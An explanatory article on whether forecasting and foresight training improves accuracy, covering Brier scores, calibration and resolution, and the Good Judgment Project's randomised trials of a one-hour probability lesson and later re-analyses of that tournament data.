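# Which forecasting and foresight training methods improve accuracy

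## How a gain in forecasting accuracy is measured

Governments, armies and companies use forecasting and foresight methods to improve people's judgment about the future before they act. Some are lessons, such as an hour on reasoning with probabilities, or a quiz that shows people how often they are wrong when they feel sure. Others are group exercises. In a scenario workshop, a group writes several accounts of the future and tests its plans against them. Members of a Delphi panel answer questions anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. A red team attacks a plan, or thinks as an opponent would. The evidence for these methods is very uneven. Most of the best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that entered a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament in 2011 and ran randomised experiments inside it.

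Measuring whether any of these methods makes people more accurate requires numerical forecasts. "There is a real possibility of a ceasefire" is consistent with any outcome. A forecast that can be scored gives a probability for a specific event, such as a 70% chance that two governments will sign a ceasefire by 31 December. If the date passes with no ceasefire, 70% may still have been a sensible estimate, so a long series of forecasts is much better evidence of accuracy than a single one.

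### The Brier score

The usual measure comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a check on rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to write down anything except what they believed. In its common modern form it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Lower is better.

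Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten statements a 90% chance of being true, and six are true. Each true statement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, which divided by ten gives a score of 0.33. If the forecaster had said 60% every time, each true statement would have added 0.16 and each false one 0.36, for a score of 0.24, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. The improvement comes entirely from stating less confidence, since the forecaster knows no more about any of the statements.

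Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, because the gap is 0.5 whatever the outcome, and 0.5 squared is 0.25. A score of 0.33 is therefore worse than answering 50% every time. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly about current facts in world affairs. Statements to which they gave 90% were true less than 60% of the time. The officials' average score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. These were quick survey answers, though, and more considered assessments might score better.

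Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for saying 100%, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. With squared gaps, the expected penalty is 0.24 for saying 60% and still 0.40 for saying 100%. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them is "fooling nobody but himself". In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

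Prizes can give forecasters a reason not to forecast honestly. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes football prediction contests in a university mathematics department, where a player in second place with a few matches left does better by gambling on extreme forecasts than by giving honest ones.

Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for "it will not happen" to the squared gap for "it will". On a yes-or-no question this exactly doubles the score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses the doubled scale for the Good Judgment Project, so a 90% forecast that comes true scores 0.02 there and 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale. Percentage changes are the same on both scales. Brier scores here use the 0 to 1 scale unless a doubled scale is mentioned.

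### Calibration, resolution, bias and noise

The score mixes two skills, and it is possible to pull them apart. Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group, and see how often the events in each group happened. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The calibration error is the squared gap between the two, averaged over all forecasts. For the forecaster who said 90% and was right six times in ten, it is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Resolution, which some researchers call discrimination, is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. It is the squared distance between the frequency in each group of forecasts with the same probability and the overall frequency, averaged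 over all forecasts. This forecaster said 90% every time, so there is only one group and resolution is zero. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and with six in ten true it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33.

A better-informed forecaster might give 80% to five of the ten statements, four of which are true, and 40% to the other five, two of which are true. Calibration is perfect, as it was for the person who said 60% throughout, but resolution lowers the score by another 0.04, to 0.20. This gain requires knowing something that separates the statements more likely to be true from the rest.

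Overconfidence is a calibration error in which stated probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the record justifies. It is the easier of the two faults to correct, since a person can do so by moving every forecast closer to 50%. Friedman's officials, for example, could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain every time.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be of very little use. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a papal conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question about whether each will be elected. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but no help. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is less well calibrated but more useful, and it has a better Brier score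 (about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

The 1% in that story is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases. Forecasters call that set the reference class. The base rate is the natural starting point for anyone who knows nothing special about the case at hand. In Brier's rain example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by giving a 30% chance of rain every time.

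Errors also divide into bias, which leans the same way across many judgments, and noise, which is random scatter unrelated to the outcome. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the difference with forecasters estimating the chance that a fair coin tossed twice lands heads both times. The base rate is 25%, and forecasting it every time scores 0.19 in the long run. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin favours heads 60 to 40 says 36% each time, and this bias raises the score to 0.20. Another hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the two, and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts are right on average, but the noise raises the score to 0.25. If the toss had really been the first of the two, the same rule would have scored 0.125. Variation in someone's forecasts can therefore come from information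 or noise, and telling them apart requires comparing the forecasts with the outcomes.

### What a 10% fall in the score means

Researchers often give their results as percentages, and a 10% fall in the Brier score might mean a move from 0.20 to 0.18. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, suggest taking the square root, which puts the score in probability units. A forecaster who always gave about 55% to the outcome that occurred would score 0.20, and one who always gave it about 58% would score 0.18.

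The gain looks larger under the formula for the expected score, though both descriptions are correct. Missing the true chance by 14 percentage points adds about 0.02 to a forecast's expected score, so removing an error of that size on every question would produce the same fall, from 0.20 to 0.18. Much of a score of 0.20 is usually uncertainty that nobody could have removed. If the best possible forecaster would have scored 0.15 on those questions, going from 0.20 to 0.18 closes two fifths of the gap. Outside games of chance, nobody knows the best possible score.

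MacKay calculates that when two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, chance can plausibly explain a gap of up to 0.02 in their scores over 100 questions. For two individuals, a difference between 0.20 and 0.18 is therefore borderline. An experiment with hundreds of people averages out much of the variation between individuals, but not the effect of the questions, which everyone shares, so confident forecasters will score well in a year with few surprises.

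### Why scores on different questions do not compare

A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b gets an expected score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A team that scores 0.05 on rare disasters may therefore know nothing beyond their frequency, while a team that scores 0.20 on close elections may know a lot. Averaging over both kinds of question doesn't solve the problem. In another example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, half the questions are coin-flips and half are 5% events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin-flips scores about 0.125 overall. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin-flips gets about 0.10 overall, and so looks much better.

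Accuracy is easiest to compare when everyone answers the same questions. In tournaments people choose their own questions, so researchers correct for difficulty. Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question, so a result of −0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation better than the average forecaster on that question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead subtracts the score of the crowd forecast, which is the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people.

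Corrections for question difficulty are less reliable when the groups share no questions. ForecastBench, a public ranking of human and AI forecasters, has used the method described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score, then adds back the average difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the human experts answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems now answer others, so the comparison is an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells those experts' forecasts and has an interest in the matter, but the point is fair, because the adjustment is only as good as the estimate of difficulty.

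### What a fair test needs

People who sign up for a forecasting course are probably keener and more numerate than people who don't, so they would forecast better even without the course. Random assignment addresses this by using a lottery to decide who takes the course, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start.

The control group should also put in about as much effort as the trained group. Studies of memory training in older adults have run into this problem. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* objects to trials that compared mental exercises with classes in software such as Excel, because people don't expect a software class to improve their mental abilities. *Working Memory Training and Speech in Noise Comprehension in Older Adults* raises the possibility that some gains come from engagement with any demanding task. A forecasting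 lesson could similarly improve accuracy by making people see themselves as diligent forecasters. The Good Judgment Project's control groups had no lesson, so its trials cannot fully rule this out.

The questions then have to settle, meaning their outcomes become known, before the forecasts can be scored. A quiz question is settled from the start, an election takes months, and a question about the technology of 2040 can't be scored for a long time. Questions can also be settled incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1–5% for an AI search tool that researchers used to decide the outcomes of machine-written questions.

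Finally, researchers must count the people who dropped out. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends reporting the number of participants at every stage because people who leave after assignment are unlikely to resemble those who stay. If 30 of 100 people abandon a dull course, mostly the careless ones, the remaining 70 will beat the control group even if the course taught them nothing. Mellers and colleagues lost 7% of their participants in the first year and 3% in the second, so dropout probably explains little of the gain they measured.

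Few studies meet all of these conditions, and it helps to grade them by design.

| Grade | Design | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Random assignment, scored forecasts of real events | A ministry draws lots among 200 analysts. Half take a course, and all of them forecast the same 60 elections and sanctions votes. The course group scores 0.18, the others 0.20. |
| B | Random assignment, quiz or estimation task | After the same lottery and course, the analysts give probabilities for 60 general-knowledge statements that afternoon. |
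| C | Random assignment, some other outcome | Half the analysts attend a scenario workshop. Everyone then rates how well prepared they feel. |
| D | Before-and-after comparison, correlation, case study or testimony | A company's planners score better in the year after a workshop, and their director credits the workshop. |

The director in the last row may have had an easier year of questions. The analysts who feel well prepared may be more confident and less accurate. Quiz results are evidence about calibration, but judging how sure to be about the length of a river is quite different from judging how sure to be about a ceasefire. The grade describes only a study's design, so a small or careless grade A study can be weaker evidence than a good grade B one. Grade A results also don't automatically apply to other subjects or longer periods, such as five-year technology forecasts. Nearly all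 of them concern geopolitical events, and the questions that Mellers and colleagues scored stayed open for 102 days on average.

### Training, procedures and foresight

Training should change a person's later judgments, so the right test is how well people forecast, without prompting, weeks or months after the lesson. A procedure, such as averaging several people's forecasts, improves an answer only while it is in use. Suppose one colleague gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, but the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. Neither colleague has learned anything, and the organisation loses the gain as soon as it stops averaging. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise,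 which is consistent with this example. Many methods sold as training are really procedures, and a test made during the exercise doesn't show which kind a method is.

Forecasting produces probabilities. Foresight explores possible futures, often so that a group will notice something it had ignored or build a plan that survives several outcomes, and it may never produce a number. A foresight method can therefore get a low grade on accuracy because nobody tried to measure its accuracy. Weather forecasters similarly distinguish a forecast's quality, which is how closely it matches what happened, from its value, which is whether it helps someone decide. The verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality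 but little value. A scenario workshop might have low quality but high value. Its organisers need evidence about plans if they say it leads to better plans, and accuracy scores if they say it makes people better at predicting.

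## One hour of probability training: the Good Judgment Project trials

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction, but a commission later found that it had none. Partly in response, the intelligence community set up a research office, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), to look for better methods of analysis. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* programme, which ran the 2011 to 2015 tournament, aimed to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness" of intelligence forecasts.

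Five university-based groups competed in IARPA's forecasting tournament. Each recruited its own forecasters, chose its own methods and sent IARPA daily probabilities for hundreds of world events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents the contest as a test of opposing views about whether anyone can improve such forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

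The tournament ran in four rounds of eight to ten months, with 100 to 150 questions in each, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. IARPA preferred questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and dropped the easier ones. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. A forecast stood until they changed it, and each person's Brier score was averaged over all the days a question stayed open. Everyone who answered enough questions received the same small payment ($150 in the first year, $250 later) regardless of accuracy, and could see their scores on a leaderboard.

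In its first year, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to nine groups of roughly 177. Volunteers took a lesson in probability, a lesson in scenario thinking, or no lesson. Within each of these categories, some worked alone, some worked alone but saw other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. People who returned for another year generally stayed in the same training group, except the scenario students, whom the project split at random in the second year between the probability lesson and no lesson. Some of the second year's controls had therefore already been taught scenario thinking, which would make the measured gain from the probability lesson smaller.

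### What the forecasters learned

The lesson took 45 minutes to an hour. Forecasters did it online before making any forecasts, answered questions along the way to check their understanding, and could return to it during the year. The first version used the acronym CHAMP.

C stands for comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives two forecasters' answers to whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One reasoned about Kim Jong Un's character, writing that he "goes to great lengths" for attention when he feels ignored. The other noted that the last known such launch had been in 2017. The second answer takes what psychologists call the outside view, which gives the forecaster a frequency to turn into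 a rough probability. Reasoning about Kim's character doesn't show whether that probability should be 10% or 60%.

H is for historical trends. Forecasters learned to extend persistent trends cautiously and to allow for the time left before the deadline. A is for averaging several estimates from polls, expert panels, models or the forecaster's own second attempt. M is for mathematical models, when a tested one exists. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, use the example of whether oil will pass $115 a barrel by a certain date. A good answer depends on how far the price is from $115 and how often it has moved that far in the same length of time.

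P is for predictable biases, such as overconfidence, wishful thinking and looking only for evidence that agrees with you. The lesson included a short calibration test, in which people said how sure they were of their answers to a quiz and then saw how many were right. They also learned the difference between calibration and resolution, and how much to change a forecast in response to news.

The project revised the lesson during the trials, partly based on observations of its best forecasters. In the third year, the checklist became CHAMPS KNOW, with a new half on politics.

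| Letter | CHAMP (first year) | CHAMPS KNOW (third and fourth years) |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Comparison classes |
| H | Historical trends | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Averaging | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical models | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Predictable biases | Post-mortem analysis |
| S | | Select the right questions to answer (third year); select how much effort to give each question (fourth year) |
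| K | | Know who holds power and what they want |
| N | | Norms and procedures that institutions follow |
| O | | Other people's points of view |
| W | | Wildcards, such as accidents and rare shocks |

The scenario lesson used the acronym QUEST: question views, use plausible best and worst cases, explore assumptions, consider several assumptions, take heed of biases. It resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received. Students looked for the main causes, imagined the best and worst outcomes, and set a range that they were 95% sure would contain the result. They also learned to make their probabilities add up to 100% across all possible outcomes, and not to overpredict change. QUEST was very different from a scenario workshop because it was a solo online lesson for people who then had to give probabilities. In the second year the project merged the two lessons into one.

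### One forecast, step by step

One tournament question from 1 September 2011 was whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. The project's best forecasters started from the base rate. Such clashes had happened in about one in five four-month periods, which gives 20%.

To illustrate the later steps with invented numbers, suppose the forecaster also finds a regional specialist who says 12%. Averaging the two estimates gives 16%. No tested model exists for clashes at sea, so the forecaster skips that step.

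By 1 November, half of the four-month period has passed without a clash. The original 16% chance of a clash meant an 84% chance of no clash over the full period. If a clash is equally likely at any time, the chance of no clash in each two-month half is √0.84, or about 92%. The chance of a clash in the remaining two months is therefore about 8%, so the forecaster should lower the estimate from 16%.

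Then coast guards start arresting more fishing crews. If a rise in arrests has been twice as common before clashes as before quiet periods, the odds of a clash double from 8:92 to 16:92, and the forecast becomes 16/108, or about 15%. The last step is to check for biases. A forecaster who thinks of the region as calm might be tempted to say 2%, and should ask whether the record justifies being that sure.

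The real forecasters also lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught fishing illegally by the South Korean coast guard, stabbed one of its officers to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, on the doubled scale that runs from 0 to 2, which is about what someone would get for saying 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone did better, scoring 1.31, equivalent to about 19%. If the base rate was right, though, lowering estimates as time passed would have improved scores in the other four periods out of five.

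### The results, year by year

The project's researchers later compared trained and untrained forecasters over all four years, counting only people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a given year. The scores are averages on the doubled scale, where lower is better.

| Year | No lesson | Lesson | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability lesson | 152 people, 0.42 | 119 people, 0.38 | 10% |
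| 1, scenario lesson | the same 152 people | 113 people, 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 people, 0.39 | 205 people, 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 people, 0.34 | 97 people, 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 people, 0.38 | 102 people, 0.35 | 7% |

One passage of the researchers' write-up mistakenly swaps the labels of the two groups in year 4, which would mean that the training made forecasters less accurate. The trained group did better on both raw and standardised scores in the summary figures, and also in the separate figures for newcomers, who made up most of that year's forecasters.

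AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a forecaster who is always 80% sure and is right 80% of the time, which earns a score of 0.32 on the doubled scale. By the same arithmetic, the year 2 gain is roughly the difference between a forecaster who is always 73% sure and one who is always 78% sure, if both are right as often as they expect. The trained and untrained groups overlapped a lot. If scores within each group follow a bell curve, a trained forecaster picked at random would have beaten an untrained one about two times in three in year 2, and a little under six times in ten in year 4.

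These are grade A trials, and four results in the same direction are unusual in research on judgment. It is less clear why the gains were smaller in the last two years. The lesson had changed, forecasters from the rival groups had joined the pool, and the questions were new. Chance could also explain some of the difference. Nobody randomly assigned people to the old or new lesson, so these explanations can't be separated.

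The 30-question minimum weakens the year 1 comparison. Random assignment had put about 177 people in each group on average, but 152 untrained people met the minimum, compared with 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. Mellers and colleagues also found that people who took either lesson that year attempted fewer questions. If less committed people fell below 30 when trained but not when untrained, the lessons would look more effective than they were. This is much less of a worry in year 2, when the project put slightly more than 200 people in each group and 194 and 205 met the minimum. Year 2 also had the largest gain.

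The analysis by Mellers and colleagues doesn't depend on the threshold either. It covers nearly 1,600 people in the first year, including those who worked in teams or saw others' forecasts, and still shows a clear benefit from training in both of the first two years. It differs on how the two lessons compared in year 1. Among people who worked alone, scenario and probability training did equally well, but across all the groups, probability training beat scenario training, which beat no training. The probability lesson's advantage was clearest among people who could see others' forecasts. The project merged the lessons the next year, so it never repeated the comparison. The results suggest that both lessons worked and that probability training was slightly better, although only one year of data supports that ranking.

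Trained forecasters were more accurate from the start of a question. In year 1, among people working alone, those who took the probability lesson averaged 0.40 for forecasts made in a question's first week, against 0.44 for the untrained. By the last week, when news had made outcomes easier to predict, the gap had narrowed to 0.29 against 0.31. This pattern is consistent with the lesson mainly giving people a better starting point.

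### How the forecasts changed

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions from the competition's first three years. They compared the probability people gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often such outcomes happened. Among people working alone, those without training were 64.9% sure on average and right 60.7% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 4.3 points. Those with training were 63.5% sure and right 61.5% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.0 points. The lesson halved overconfidence, mostly by making people less sure. Among people in teams, training cut overconfidence from 2.8 points to 0.7.

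Researchers often find that the benefits of training fade, but Moore and colleagues found no fading over the forecasting year. They suspect that regular scores helped people retain what they learned. Everyone in the tournament got scores, trained or not, so the trials can't show how long the effect would last in a workplace where forecasts aren't scored.

The lesson improved accuracy by more than toning down forecasts can explain. Overstating every probability by 4.3 points would add about 0.0018 to a Brier score on the ordinary 0 to 1 scale, and overstating it by 2.0 points would add about 0.0004. The improvement in year 1 was about 0.02, more than ten times the difference between those two amounts. Larger errors in both directions partly cancel out in averages, so better calibration must have contributed more than this calculation suggests. The worst errors came from people who claimed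 certainty. Forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time.

Mellers and colleagues split the score for the first two years into calibration and resolution and found that training improved both. The gain in calibration was barely statistically significant, and the gain in resolution clearly was. Resolution can improve even when people pick the right outcome hardly more often, as in Moore's figures. Someone who says 70% about everything may be right as often as someone who says 90% about the clear cases and 55% about the murky ones, but the second person's forecasts are more informative. Later re-analyses of the same data have tried to estimate how much of this improvement came from new information and how much from less noise.

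### Which parts of the lesson mattered

In the fourth year the project asked trained forecasters to tick a box for each CHAMPS KNOW principle behind a forecast. They submitted 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one box on 69% of them. Forecasts with "comparison classes" ticked had an average score of 0.17, where lower is better. Forecasts that trained forecasters explained without ticking a box averaged 0.37, and those the control group explained averaged 0.49. Forecasts with mathematical models or the S principle (where to spend effort) ticked also scored well, averaging 0.26 each, but when all ten principles were tested together, only comparison classes had a statistically clear link with better accuracy.

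The political half of the checklist showed no benefit. Scores were no better when people said they had considered powerful players, institutional norms or wildcards, and were worse (0.63) when they said they had drawn on other perspectives.

These results are correlations, even though they come from a randomised trial, because the lottery decided who took the lesson but not who used a reference class on which question. Questions with an obvious reference class, such as whether an incumbent will win an election, may also be easier to get right. Better forecasters may also favour reference classes but be more accurate for other reasons. The post-mortem principle shows how badly such correlations can mislead. Forecasts with that box ticked had the worst average of all, 1.04, probably because people hold post-mortems after getting something wrong.

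Forecasters may also tick a box for a method they didn't use. Karvetski and colleagues, a team that includes Tetlock and Mellers, call the evidence from the boxes "far from decisive" because people often misremember how they reached a judgment. They trained a text classifier to spot reference classes in what forecasters had written and applied it to several IARPA tournaments. The best forecasters used more reference classes, and so did people randomly assigned to training.

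The second finding is stronger than the first because an experiment showed that the lesson changed how people explained their forecasts. It doesn't establish that this change made them more accurate. The classifier relies on words such as "last", "average" and "year", so it may partly be detecting people who have learned the lesson's writing style. A proper test would teach reference classes alone to one group and the rest of the checklist to another. The project designed its lesson to win a tournament and never ran that test, and Moore and colleagues say they can't tell which elements helped.

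The trials don't prove that the political half of the lesson was useless. Its principles weren't associated with better scores, and the gains were smaller in the two years that included it, but no group in those years took the lesson without it.

### Returning to the same question

Trained and untrained people made about the same number of forecasts in total, but the trained ones covered fewer questions and made more forecasts on each. In year 1 they made 1.58 forecasts per question, against 1.35 for the controls. The figures were 4.27 against 1.90 in year 3 and 3.11 against 2.53 in year 4.

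The lesson may have worked partly by leading people to forecast the same question more than once. People who revisit a question can take account of news and of the time that has passed, and because the score is an average over days, an early correction improves the score for many days. The researchers estimated that in year 1 repeated forecasting accounted for about 0.02 of the total gap of 0.12 on the standardised scale, or a sixth. They say in their summary that it played a role in three of the four years, but their detailed results support this only in years 1 and 3. When Mellers and colleagues controlled for the number of forecasts and the date of the first one, the benefit of training remained.

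Here too, nobody assigned people to update more, so those who did may simply have cared more about the question. If the effect is real, an organisation could get some of it without training by requiring someone to review every open forecast each fortnight, though the trials didn't test such a rule.

Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. Untrained people in their second year scored the same as untrained newcomers, and in the third year the untrained veterans were 9% worse than the newcomers. Moore and colleagues also found no improvement in calibration with years of participation. Surprisingly, an hour's instruction helped forecasters more than another year of practice, even though they had hundreds of questions and regular scores to learn from. General ability predicted accuracy, but after the first year there was no sign that abler people gained more or less from the lesson than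 others.

### Who took part, and what they were forecasting

Entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the first two years, 83% of the forecasters were men, 76% were US citizens and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They volunteered to spend hours each week on world news for very little money. Less educated people might gain more from an hour on base rates, because they have more to learn, or less, because they may be less at ease with numbers, and the trials don't show which. Analysts sent on a course by their employer are also unlikely to be as keen as these volunteers.

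The controls had no lesson, so a placebo effect remains possible. In the fourth year, trained forecasters spent 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing explanations and the controls spent 4.1, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence that training didn't just make people work harder, though they could have taken more care without taking more time. An hour-long lesson on something unrelated to probability, such as the history of the United Nations, would have been a better control.

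The people who designed the lesson also ran and analysed the trials. Others can now check the work, because IARPA (2017) announced the release of the project's data, which include millions of forecasts from all four years.

The questions were about geopolitics and economics, and over the first three years they stayed open for 114 days on average and 549 days at most. The AI Impacts review suggests that the habits taught in the lesson look like general skills for finding out what is true, but accepts that the data provide no direct evidence about forecasting events decades away. The data also include little about technology. Karvetski and colleagues classify 15 of 399 questions from IARPA's 2019 tournament as technology, and their two examples concern a nuclear accident and a deal between two Italian telecoms companies.

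## What later analyses found in the same tournament data

The Good Judgment Project's trials did not establish why the lesson worked. Trained forecasters were better at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened, but they may have known more about those events or may just have been less erratic. IARPA later released the data, and five re-analyses have measured the lesson's effect in different ways. They support the view that the lesson made forecasts steadier and less extreme. Some also cast doubt on the claim in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), the project's own write-up, that the lesson improved accuracy in all four years.

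### Less noise, about the same information

Satopää and colleagues, a team that includes Tetlock and Mellers, built a model that splits a gain in accuracy into less bias, more information and less noise. They call it the BIN model, after the three initials. In the model, all the evidence bearing on an event adds up to a number, and the event happens if that number is above zero. A forecaster picks up some of the evidence, along with things that have no bearing on the outcome, and forms an impression, which is another number. If Z* is the true total and Z is the forecaster's impression, then

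- bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*
- information is the covariance of Z and Z*, which measures how closely they move together
- noise is the variance of Z minus the information, which is the movement in Z that has nothing to do with Z*.

The forecaster's stated probability is Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability. Nobody can observe Z or Z*, so the researchers estimated the three quantities from how each group's forecasts lined up with the outcomes. They had to assume that people don't know about their own bias and noise. If people knew, they would correct for both, and the researchers could no longer estimate them from the forecasts.

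The analysis used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for 180 days or less. Where necessary, the researchers flipped the answers and forecasts so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They took each person's forecast as it stood 30 days before the question was settled. The analysis covered 191 questions for people working alone. The trained group scored 0.19 and the untrained group 0.21.

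| | No lesson | Lesson | Fall in Brier score due to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.8% |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0% |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 6.2% |

Noise, information and bias interact, so the share of the effect credited to each depends on the order in which the calculation changes them. The researchers therefore averaged the results over all six orders. Among people working in teams, they again traced most of the lesson's effect to noise (10.0%), with small contributions from information (1.3%) and bias (0.9%).

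The positive bias means that both groups overestimated the chance of change. Only about 19% of the possible changes happened. Someone who gave each a 19% chance would have scored about 0.15, better than either group, though nobody could have known that figure in advance. The result is awkward for the lesson, which began by advising people to start from a base rate. Satopää and colleagues suggest that noise is easier to reduce because people can simply avoid extreme probabilities. Reducing the bias means working out a base rate for each question, which takes skill and effort.

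Noise lowers resolution, so the result is consistent with the finding by Mellers and colleagues that training improved resolution. Suppose a forecaster can sort 100 questions into 50 with a 70% chance of a yes and 50 with a 20% chance. Forecasts of 70% and 20% would be perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.0625. If the forecaster carelessly swaps the two numbers on one question in five, events given 70% happen 60% of the time, and events given 20% happen 30% of the time. Resolution falls to 0.0225, although the forecaster knows as much as before. The forecasts are also overconfident, since both probabilities are now too extreme.

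The BIN model therefore counts overconfidence as noise and uses "bias" only for leaning towards or away from change, so the fall in noise is partly the fall in overconfidence that Moore and colleagues had already measured. The noise term also includes whatever the model doesn't otherwise explain, so it could contain systematic errors. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but their method recovered the right values from simulated data in which they had set the bias, information and noise. Their analysis doesn't dispute that the lesson helped, but attributes the improvement to people making fewer random errors rather than picking up more information.

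Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (2025), in *How does training improve individual forecasts?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used only each person's first forecast on each question, 39,481 forecasts from 851 people over two years, so the trained group's more frequent revisions couldn't affect the result. They then separated two kinds of error. Someone who says 10% for things that happen 20% of the time, and 90% for things that happen 80% of the time, is too low at one end and too high at the other. They call this compensatory bias. Someone whose probabilities are too high across the whole range has a non-compensatory bias.

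Training reduced compensatory bias in both years but non-compensatory bias only in the second. The reduction in over-extreme probabilities is the more consistent result and agrees with what Moore and colleagues found, but it concerns calibration, not resolution.

### Forecasters who wait

News usually makes a question easier as its deadline approaches, so a forecaster can get a better score by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that the usual tournament score doesn't correct for this, because it averages a person's errors only from the day of their first forecast. Standardising scores within each question, as Mellers and colleagues did, doesn't correct for it either, since two people answering the same question may have started months apart.

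Schuler and colleagues propose a time-weighted Brier score. On the 0 to 1 scale (they use the doubled one), it is

time-weighted score = Σ wₜ(pₜ − o)² / Σ wₜ

where pₜ is the forecast on day t and wₜ is a weight that grows as the question goes on. In the simplest version wₜ equals t, so day 100 counts a hundred times as much as day 1. A day without a forecast counts as a forecast of 50%, which adds an error of 0.25.

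The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens. Two people both think the chance is 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest, but one of them submits no forecast until day 51. The table shows their scores, where lower is better.

| How the score treats time | Starts on day 1 | Starts on day 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only days from the first forecast | 0.085 | 0.010 |
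| Fills missing days with the average error of other forecasters (0.20 here) | 0.085 | 0.105 |
| Fills missing days with a 50% forecast | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Fills missing days with a 50% forecast and gives later days more weight | 0.048 | 0.071 |

Schuler and colleagues calculated all four kinds of score for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions from the tournament's four years. People who had taken the lesson did better on the usual score, but the researchers found no statistically significant link between training and accuracy on the other three.

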